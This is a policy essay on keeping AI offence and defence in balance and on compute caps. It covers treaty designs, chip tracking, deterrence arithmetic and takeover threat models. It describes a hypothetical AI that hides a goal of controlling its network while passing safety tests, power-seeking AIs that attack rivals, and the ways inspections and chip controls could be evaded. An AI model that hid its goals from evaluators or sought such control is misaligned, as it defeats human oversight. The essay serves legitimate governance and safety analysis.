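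The objection Buterin found most compelling is that if superintelligence is about six years away, there may not be time to build all these defences first. He answers that he would start with legal liability for harm and, if that were too weak, would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One way to do this would be to make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies signed a fresh authorisation every week. Each signature would cover every chip at once, so the bodies could not switch off newcomers while letting incumbents carry on. A pause for everyone is quite different from a closed order, but whoever held the signing keys would have a great deal of power.

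### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. But she thinks trying to keep dangerous models from them indefinitely would be ineffective and harmful to freedom. Her reason is that the cost of matching any given level of AI performance falls quickly after someone first reaches it, so a model that can help a novice hack a power grid keeps getting cheaper even as training the best model in the world gets more expensive.

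Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

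The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear non-proliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though nuclear weapons require a scarce ingredient. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. The paper recommends working on adaptation as well, meaning reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread to a given degree.

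Toner calls the time defenders have to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a frontier model shows what attackers will soon be able to do and ends when they can do it. During that time, governments could help power and water companies rebuild their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in drugs that work against many viruses. Defenders with early access to the new model could use it to help, but much of the work needs no AI.

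The buffer is useful only if it lasts at least as long as the preparations. If a capability takes two years to spread and society needs three years to prepare, society is exposed for a year. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier and delaying their spread. Six months of each would close the gap in this example, but if faster AI progress shortened the spread by a year, the year of exposure would return. And if a new threat appeared every six months, society would have to run six three-year programmes at once.

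Toner is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to adapt.

Her argument is also narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only the misuse of capabilities that have already become cheap. She thinks export controls on chips are much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of actors who can build frontier models, and she is far less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from an AI that tried to take over. So someone can consistently agree with Toner about terrorists and still want to limit who builds superintelligence.

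### What happens when both sides invest more

AI will probably make both attackers and defenders more capable, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study how the balance shifts as both sides increase their investment. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Let a system have N flaws, and let the attacker find A of them and the defender D. If each side's finds are a random selection, the expected number of zero-days is

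S = A × (N − D) / N.

If an attacker and a defender search equally hard for a system's ten flaws and each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days (flaws the defender has not found), because the two will rarely find the same flaw. When each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The number then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine, and to zero when the defender finds all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, for cases where growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers initially exploit gaps that defenders haven't covered, but with enough investment defenders can close them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of ground invasion follows the same pattern. An army too small to hold its whole border leaves weak points where an attacker can concentrate. In 1940, Germany went around the fortified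 Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border. The two researchers think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

If better AI simply means that both sides search more for software flaws, it could help hackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous. AI tools might overlap more than human experts do in the flaws they find, which would favour the defender from the start. But this simple model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add as they keep writing code. Defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

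Defenders also have to search for the flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that OD-scaling is relevant only if companies invest in defence. Leading technology companies probably will, but a hospital running old software may not. In the paper's model, if attackers find nine of the hospital's ten flaws while the hospital finds one, they can expect 8.1 zero-days, compared with 0.9 if the hospital had matched their effort. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe, which would give even reluctant organisations a reason to secure their systems.

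The model has only one attacker, so it doesn't capture the added risk from having many. Suppose defenders have fixed nine of the ten flaws and each attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding the last one. With twenty independent attackers, the chance that at least one finds it is 88 per cent. Defenders therefore need to get much closer to fixing every flaw in an open world than in a world with one or two rivals.

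*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a less hopeful model, in which the defender's use of AI creates an opening for the attacker. The attacker invests partly in eroding the defender's AI. This achieves nothing when the defender has no AI and more as the defender adds it, so an initial defensive advantage can shrink as defensive spending grows. The result concerns the value of the next unit of investment, and the final outcome depends on costs and on how each side responds. It is still a reason not to treat OD-scaling as a law. Whether defenders ever reach saturation seems to depend on whether their tools close gaps faster than they create them.

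The pattern may not extend beyond software and land war. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the conditions for OD-scaling, though defence against drone swarms may. Where defence does not scale this way, incumbents might not be able to compensate with better models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Leaders also lose their edge if a field reaches a performance ceiling, because latecomers eventually match their models.

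*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that judging whether offence or defence is ahead overall is probably of little use, since the aim is to push the balance towards defence wherever it stands now. A model by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, gives some reason to doubt that every such push helps. In the model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily on arms to deter attacks and fight damaging wars when deterrence fails. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quicker and smaller, so a push towards defence that only reduced a large offensive advantage to a moderate one could leave the states worse off.

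If that is right, a partial shift towards defence could leave states worse off than no shift. I wouldn't rely heavily on this for advanced AI, because a war with engineered pathogens might be quick but still large. But it does suggest that a half-built defence won't necessarily give half the protection of a finished one.

### Defences domain by domain

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) ask whether AI that reliably follows its operators' intentions could stop hostile AI capable of taking over. They go through the areas where an attack might come. They call their estimates speculative and used AI to help write the analysis, so the table is best read as a list of what defenders would have to cover.

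| Domain | Estimated balance now | Proposed defences | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours offence | Early detection, fast vaccine design, dispersed manufacturing, DNA screening | Whether detection can keep up with new pathogens |
| Software | Moderately favours offence | Mathematically verified code, automatic patching, secure hardware | How quickly defenders adopt them |
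| Information | Unclear, perhaps favours offence | Content authentication, manipulation detection, AI advisers | Whether AI can overcome people's strong convictions |
| Physical sites | Depends on context | Hardened infrastructure, counter-drone systems, rapid response | Whether attackers invent new weapons |
| The economy | Uncertain | Trusted AI occupying profitable roles before hostile AI can | How much money a hostile AI needs, and whether it can steal it |

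Barten and Martin recommend several imperfect layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. In their hypothetical example, a logistics AI passes its safety tests while hiding a goal of controlling its network. Security monitors later detect strange traffic, other monitors detect unusual computing use, and humans isolate the system in time.

They also identify the main weakness of this approach, which they call the single domain theorem. If an attacker can take over by winning in one domain, success in the others doesn't save the defender. Suppose each layer of defence fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Three layers then all fail together 0.1 per cent of the time, and an attacker who tries six domains with three layers each gets through about 0.6 per cent of the time. If one of the six has only a single layer, this rises to about 10 per cent, and spending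 more on the other five would barely change it. On Barten and Martin's estimates, biology is the weakest domain, and mirror life would be an extreme case of that weakness.

Defenders also have to obey the law. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers and pay accomplices with stolen money. A defensive AI working for the police could act only after a crime and only on its own territory, and one working for an army might start a war by acting abroad. The public may reject some of the best defences, such as vaccines that spread from person to person. Working within the law also helps defenders, who can openly get money, staff and cooperation from the authorities, but Barten and Martin leave the overall balance uncertain. In a comment on their analysis, Herd says that such measures would help against AI of roughly human ability but not against superintelligence, and so would add months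 to years of safety.

### Whether several AI powers are safer than one

The dangers discussed so far come mostly from people whose AI obeys them. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that seek power for themselves, and argue that humanity would probably be safer with several such systems than with one.

They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Those allies might be enough to protect people, and humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

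This depends on the systems' values being independent. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 per cent. But developers may use similar training methods and make the same mistakes, in which case all ten could turn out unfriendly, and having more of them would add little. One friendly system might also be unable to do much against nine hostile ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves warn of prolonged war between AIs, in which humans could die as bystanders, and call their conclusion tentative.

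A world of several AI powers also has to come about before it can be safe. In their simplest model, the first system attacks as soon as it can, and a later one survives only if it has its defences ready by then. The first system wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system trails the first. With a lag of 15 days and a defence that takes 3 days, the second system survives an attack that takes 30 days to prepare. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, it has no chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that preparing a defence will take longer than preparing an attack, and that the lag will be longer than the attack time too. Either would be enough to give the first system victory in this model. They therefore think the safer outcome is the one that needs help.

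The lag tends to shrink as more projects compete, so excluding newcomers would tend to lengthen it and make a single winner more likely. Someone who fears a lone AI ruler more than many competitors therefore has a reason to let some newcomers in. But the model leaves out retaliation, and a first system that expected retaliation might not attack.

### The attacker's dilemma

The attacker's dilemma is that someone planning a secret attack has to avoid notice at every stage, because the defenders need to notice only one. This reverses the idea that an attacker needs only one success.

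Let G be what a cheater gains if nobody detects the attempt, P the penalty if someone does, and d the chance of detection. Cheating pays if (1 − d)G is greater than dP, which is the same as

d < G / (G + P).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of detection, so even quite poor monitoring is enough to deter a rational cheater. This case is encouraging for an open order, because ordinary inspections, whistleblowers and satellite images might together reach 10 per cent without anyone controlling who holds AI.

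But if the gain is 1,000, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent. Control of the world's future could easily be a prize of that relative size. The defenders could lower the threshold back to 10 per cent by raising the penalty to 9,000, but perhaps no one could credibly threaten a penalty that large.

Secret programmes are easier to detect when they take many steps. If every step carries an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, a cheater who needs 24 steps has about a 92 per cent chance of being found out. Large projects also involve more people who might leak. But an AI that could do all the work in few steps and without staff would remove much of this protection.

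Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. If defenders identify the right culprit only half the time, the expected penalty in the first example drops from 90 to 45 and the threshold rises from 10 to 18 per cent. An attacker who can make an attack look like a rival's work may both escape punishment and cause the victim to retaliate against that rival.

Herd's point that a successful attacker leaves nobody to retaliate is a bigger problem for the formula, because P becomes zero and cheating then pays at any chance of detection below 100 per cent. Detection doesn't help once the attacker is unstoppable, so d has to be the chance of catching the project in time. Herd allows that deterrence might last longer if everyone agreed not to build superintelligence.

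The vanishing penalty is probably the most serious objection to relying on deterrence, but it assumes that an attacker could destroy everyone who could punish it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. Nuclear command systems can stay disconnected from outside networks, for example, which protects them from a disabling cyberattack. So a nuclear state could probably still punish an early attacker that it could identify and reach. States without nuclear weapons would need a protector, and a small group of attackers with no territory would have much less to fear from retaliation. Threats to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished could cover some of these cases.

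### How far AI has cheapened attack so far

The best direct evidence on biological weapons comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Few people in either group completed the core sequence of tasks, and access to AI made no significant difference to how many did, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

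The trial counts against the claim that a chatbot could already turn a beginner into a virologist in 2025. It cannot show that later models are equally unhelpful. Because so few people finished, it could also have missed a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have more of the practical skills and might instead use AI for planning or design.

AI has made more obvious progress in hacking. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had AI agents attack simulated company networks. Each attack took dozens of linked steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. The strongest models sometimes completed the whole attack without human help.

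These simulated networks had no active defenders, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the chance of detection in the attacker's dilemma was zero. The tests therefore show that the models have the skills to attack a weakly protected network, but not that they could get through a well-defended one. They also measure only offence, since nobody was using equally good AI to find and fix the flaws first.

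AI may help hackers much more than it helps makers of biological weapons, because hacking happens entirely on computers, while laboratory work needs trained manual skill. But the results of the laboratory trial and the network tests can't be fairly compared, because the trial used older models and measured people instead of autonomous agents.

### Signs that defence is winning or losing

In software, the clearest sign of successful defence would be that AI tools searching the same code increasingly find the same flaws, and that repeated searches find fewer new ones. That would suggest defenders are running out of flaws to find. Continuing to find serious flaws in code that several tools had already checked would suggest that many remain. Hospitals and small utilities are a better test than leading technology companies. If they still take months to install fixes for flaws that attackers can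 exploit within days, the defensive tools aren't protecting the people who need them.

Network tests would be more informative if they included defenders. If researchers gave attackers and defenders equally capable AI and then doubled both sides' computing budgets, OD-scaling predicts that attacks would eventually succeed less often. A success rate that kept climbing at high budgets would be evidence against OD-scaling, at least for that kind of network.

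For biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current models and include participants who have some training. A large advantage for the AI group would be worrying unless countermeasures were improving just as fast. Governments could measure their progress by running drills to time how long it takes to detect an unfamiliar pathogen, design a vaccine and produce enough of it. Comparing that time with the number of months between a capability appearing in a frontier model and first appearing in a downloadable one would show whether the adaptation buffer is long enough.

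Deterrence is harder to test, but exercises could help. One team could try to hide a large AI project, and inspectors would succeed only if they found it before a set deadline. Finding one project in five would deter a cheater with little to gain, but if the prize is control of the future, even finding nine in ten would probably not deter anyone.

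## Limiting who may build powerful AI

Because the risk of getting caught may not stop a determined newcomer, a closed order also has to make secret projects hard to start. Incumbents have a big advantage because training a powerful model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which can't be copied like software. For now, whoever controls the supply of these chips can do a lot to limit who builds AI.

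The most detailed plan for using that control comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes looser limits that rely more on controls inside the chips. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had the same purpose and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

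These plans would bind incumbents as well as newcomers, so none of them is a defensive equilibrium. But a group of incumbents that wanted to exempt itself would have to do much the same things: choose what to count, set a limit, find the hardware, check how people use it and punish those who break the rules.

### What to count

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the compute used to train a model. Banning dangerous abilities directly would be ideal, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and afterwards the dangerous model already exists. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Inspectors can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

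Aguirre's total for a model also includes the compute used to prepare its data and to train any larger model whose outputs it learned from. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the limit by training a small model to imitate a big one. He would also cap how fast a finished system may run, because a system that thinks hundreds of times faster than people could be dangerous even if its training stayed within the limit.

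Compute is a poor guide to the danger of specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Monitoring under the MIRI draft would begin at a hundred times that level, yet tools similar to AlphaFold could help someone design a biological weapon. A compute limit is therefore much better suited to preventing superintelligence than to preventing every cheap weapon, although cheap weapons are the main argument for excluding weak newcomers.

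A limit on compute would also fail if researchers kept finding ways to train powerful AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, but not work on applications such as medical diagnosis. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and protect those who report violations.

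That might catch a large secret programme, which would need many of the same experts. The draft's commentary acknowledges that it would be much less likely to catch a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers. Research is the hardest to verify of the things a ban could count, and the ban depends more on verifying it each year.

### Where to set the limit

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limit is strict enough that it would have prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

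Aguirre starts with a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. No developer had used that much compute to train a model when he wrote in March 2025, though some may well have since. He would require developers to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP. His cap on running speed is 10^20 FLOP per second, very roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that both proposals use as a yardstick.

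The choice between these limits determines how small a cluster of chips inspectors have to find.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Becoming quite difficult |
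| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Difficult |

*Times to 10^24 and difficulty follow Scher and colleagues; times to 10^27 scale them up by a thousand.*

To enforce a cap of 10^27, inspectors mainly need to find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which they can probably do today. A cap of 10^24 would require them to find clusters of a hundred chips or even fewer, so the MIRI draft requires monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

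The lower limit, however, provides several years of margin as training methods improve. If the compute needed for the same result falls to a third each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce in 6.3 years what takes 10^27 today. Aguirre's cap would then have to come down to roughly where the MIRI draft starts. Scher and colleagues accept a harder search now in exchange for that margin.

Their draft would do much more to keep newcomers from building new frontier models than from altering existing ones. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, and would ban only further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. But a newcomer with 16 H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, could do that much training in about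 73 days, and removing a model's safeguards takes much less.

Published models also help newcomers catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Developers who can start from a recent open-weight model might need less time, so a settlement that restricts training but lets its members publish frontier weights would undermine its own restrictions.

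### Finding the chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, similar to the average American home, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can see the power lines and waste heat. Someone could put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, but Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter. They think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

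Smaller clusters require more ordinary police work. Under the draft, owners would have 120 days to register any cluster above the limit and move it to a declared site. Governments would compare the declarations with sales records, interview technicians, pay people to hand over chips and pose as black-market buyers. Most of these methods are only somewhat useful for the smallest clusters.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the memory market. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China is building its own supply chain, so tracking every new chip would require its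 cooperation.

A lot of hardware can escape weaker controls. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If someone gathered even 100,000 of these chips in one place, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Divided into clusters of 16, one to a room, the same 100,000 chips would fill 6,250 rooms. The tenfold uncertainty is also a problem, because inspectors can't confirm that a register of chips is complete when they don't know how many it should contain.

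The risk from smuggled chips is somewhat limited, because AI chips usually last only a few years and a government that had joined the treaty would be searching for smuggled chips within its own borders. But a government that wanted a secret stockpile could blame smugglers for the missing chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre full of registered chips looks the same from outside whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. But with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model), so inspectors could fit slow cables that allow only inference. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

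Aguirre would do much more of this through the chips themselves. A chip could sign messages with a secret key, and its reply time would put an upper limit on its distance. If a reply arrives within two milliseconds, for example, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Chips could also refuse to connect to any chip that isn't on an approved list, and stop working when a licence for a certain amount of computation ran out. Aguirre says current chips contain the hardware for a first version, and compares the approach to the way Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely.

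Scher and colleagues are much more cautious. They cite a 2024 estimate that controls good enough to resist capable states would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the following year or so. In the meantime, chip owners could decline to install the necessary updates, and a government could probably break the chips' security.

Both views may be right about different kinds of cheat. The existing features might stop a company that fears prosecution, but probably wouldn't stop an intelligence agency with a laboratory and a few hundred chips to practise on. On those estimates, a treaty signed by rivals in 2026 would have to rely on inspectors inside the data centres. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off.

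Inspectors may now need to police some inference too. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors only had to watch for training. METR's best guess is that a large speed-up in research at Anthropic came mostly from the company's own AI, which suggests that this is no longer safe to assume. A newcomer with such a model could use permitted chips to look for better training methods. Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming, which is much harder than telling training from inference. Scher and colleagues warn that it might become impossible.

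### Punishing breaches in time

The draft treaty allows penalties to escalate from sanctions and visa bans to cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. An attacking state would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat was gone.

The inspection timetable looks slow for the largest sites. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors after a challenge, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. The delay may not matter much if the limit is far below the dangerous level, since a cheat would have to keep training for much longer, but it would matter a great deal if better methods had lowered the dangerous level to near the limit.

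A bigger problem is that Scher and colleagues require every member of an executive council to agree to an inspection. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Each country's own intelligence operations might well expose a violation by the other, but the council's procedure would work much better against newcomers than against its own members.

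Letting members keep using their chips also means they could withdraw and start training soon afterwards. If everyone destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues think losing the benefits of existing AI would be too great a sacrifice. They would instead let the council limit how many chips factories produce each year.

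### Why falling costs help newcomers and incumbents

Even a ban that works perfectly at first gets harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown attribute the falling cost to better chips, which provide more computation per dollar, and better methods, which get more from each computation. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over 1,000 dollars in 2017 to about 5 dollars by 2021.

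"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects of the falling cost of training AI. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level with the same money. So a newcomer who can now match last year's best models may still be just as far behind this year's.

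An incumbent might spend 10 billion dollars training a model while a newcomer has 10 million. If costs fall by a factor of a thousand, the newcomer can build what the incumbent built at the start, but the incumbent's 10 billion now buys a system that would originally have cost 10 trillion. The incumbent still has a thousand times as much effective compute, and its lead grows if it also spends more.

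Incumbents' lead in AI is useful if the smarter side wins conflicts, but it doesn't help against a cheap weapon with no defence. To stop newcomers from making such a weapon, incumbents would have to keep them permanently below the level of AI it requires.

Incumbents also face an awkward choice about whether to exempt themselves from a cap. A cap that binds everyone stops incumbents from using the performance effect, so newcomers gradually catch up with them at the cap. If incumbents exempt themselves, they keep their lead, but their researchers go on finding methods that would help newcomers. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that companies now publish few of these methods, but that the methods still spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. An order that exempts incumbents would have to control its own researchers very tightly.

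### How fast training gets cheaper

How long a ban could work depends heavily on algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Several estimates are close to a three- or fourfold reduction a year, including three listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed a factor of about 4 in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3.

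MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that the rate has recently been between 16 and 60 times a year, compared with the commonly cited figure of 3. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. The figure of 3 comes from a study of 2012 to 2023 that focuses on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. The MIRI analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, when developers refine a model's behaviour and teach it to reason. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

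The higher figure could be an overestimate. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on popular tests, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. Models that reason at length also use more compute when they answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* calculated that the training compute needed to reach three of the levels of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, and thought these figures reasonable, or maybe slightly high.

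The choice of test also affects the estimate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that in image recognition, an easy target makes better methods look less important because early models could reach it just by using more compute. With a hard target, methods seem to account for almost all the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A sixfold fall per year is a reasonable middle case, but it is not a measurement.

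Epoch AI also suggests that most of the improvement might come from better training data. If so, a ban on research into algorithms would miss much of it. The MIRI draft does control methods of selecting and generating data, but a finished dataset is easy to copy. A newcomer who obtained one could skip years of work without doing any forbidden research.

Suppose a dangerous system costs 10 billion dollars to train today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year and compute is the only cost, the price reaches 10 million dollars after

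log(1,000) / log(r) years.

The third column of the results table adds the improvement in chips, using the finding cited by Pilz, Heim and Brown that computation per dollar doubled about every two years. The last column shows how long it takes for one H100 to do what needs 16 today, if chips don't improve.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | $10 billion to $10 million | Same, with cheaper computation | 16 chips to one |
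|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 4.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |

These are rough figures. Newcomers also have to pay staff, gather data and learn the methods, and developers may not be able to shrink a superintelligence as much as they have shrunk chatbots. The 16 to 60 range also measures how quickly followers catch up with abilities that somebody has already demonstrated. Followers can often learn from the leader, for instance by training on its model's outputs. If a treaty stopped everyone, followers would have less to learn from and would probably catch up more slowly. If incumbents kept going, the higher rates would be more relevant.

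Average rates of progress can also mislead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, about two years of progress at the usual rate. Regulators have time to lower the limit when progress is steady, but they might not after a jump like that.

### Smaller sites and wider surveillance

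The fall in cost from 10 billion dollars to 10 million would also cut the number of chips a project needs from 100,000 to 100. Satellites can see the data centre needed for 100,000 chips, but 100 chips would draw about 70 kilowatts, which a modest commercial building could supply. To keep preventing people from building the same system, inspectors would have to search far more places with less effective methods. Aguirre concedes that faster hardware would bring smaller clusters and even single chips under his controls, and that his caps might need to be tighter or might become irrelevant.

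Newcomers might not need to put their chips in one place either. In decentralised training, many small clusters work on one model over ordinary networks. A thousand hidden sites with 16 H100s each could do 10^24 FLOP of training in about a week, even if slow connections wasted nine tenths of their capacity, although 10^27 would take 20 years. Hiding a thousand sites would be difficult, since one informer might expose many of them, but fewer sites would be needed if training required less compute.

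The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by treating chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster and bans research into decentralised training. These rules slow cheating, but inspectors can enforce them only at sites they know about.

At first, few private citizens would notice the controls, because hardly anyone owns 16 H100s. After a few years of progress, enforcement could involve universities, small companies and people with one expensive computer. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued at historical rates. They don't know whether anyone could monitor all those computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. They propose the research ban largely to avoid reaching that point.

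The research ban would also require surveillance, since governments would follow researchers' careers and question them about their work. If it works, watching a few thousand researchers now seems clearly better than having to watch millions of computer owners later. But if a few researchers secretly find a cheaper method, governments could end up watching both groups.

Based on the numbers above, a ban on newcomers might hold for about two to six years before the sites become very hard to find, and for longer if the research ban slows progress or the limit starts well below the danger level. Pilz, Heim and Brown reach a similar view of long pauses. They expect more and more actors to become able to build dangerous models, and suspect that full control may be impossible even with global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

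### Monitoring that reveals less

Better technology could at least make monitoring less intrusive. Aguirre proposes that chips report only how much computation they perform, without revealing the data or the model. Outsiders could read the monitoring software to confirm that it records nothing else. A chip could also produce cryptographic proof that a training run used a particular program, dataset and amount of compute, so the developer wouldn't have to let inspectors watch the whole run.

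Aguirre suggests that a chip might need signed permission from a minimum number of authorities, such as three out of five. No single government could then approve a secret project, and two could refuse to sign without stopping everyone else's work. Unlike Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures, Aguirre's licences could apply to individual users. This is more flexible, but it could also make it easy for incumbents to switch off newcomers' chips while keeping their own running.

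The MIRI draft protects secrets by more traditional means. Inspectors could examine code and data on site but not take any away, and military data centres could rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign visitors. These limits would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but they would also weaken inspections at some of the places where a state would be most likely to hide a project.

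Privacy-preserving monitoring works only on chips with the right features. It can't detect a smuggled chip that never reports, or an old gaming computer without those controls. Aguirre expects objections over privacy, and admits that at the national level his plan looks a lot like nationalising computation. Sharing the keys reduces the risk that one government will abuse them, but it doesn't protect newcomers if all the key holders are incumbents.

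### Signs that a ban is failing

To detect early whether a ban was weakening, regulators could test the best models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, which the ban would still permit, on secret tasks each year. If those models began to match models that had needed 10^26 FLOP when the ban started, the limit's margin would have shrunk a hundredfold, regardless of the official estimates of algorithmic progress. Frequent cuts to the limit would also suggest that the ban was weakening, especially once the limit fell below 16 chips.

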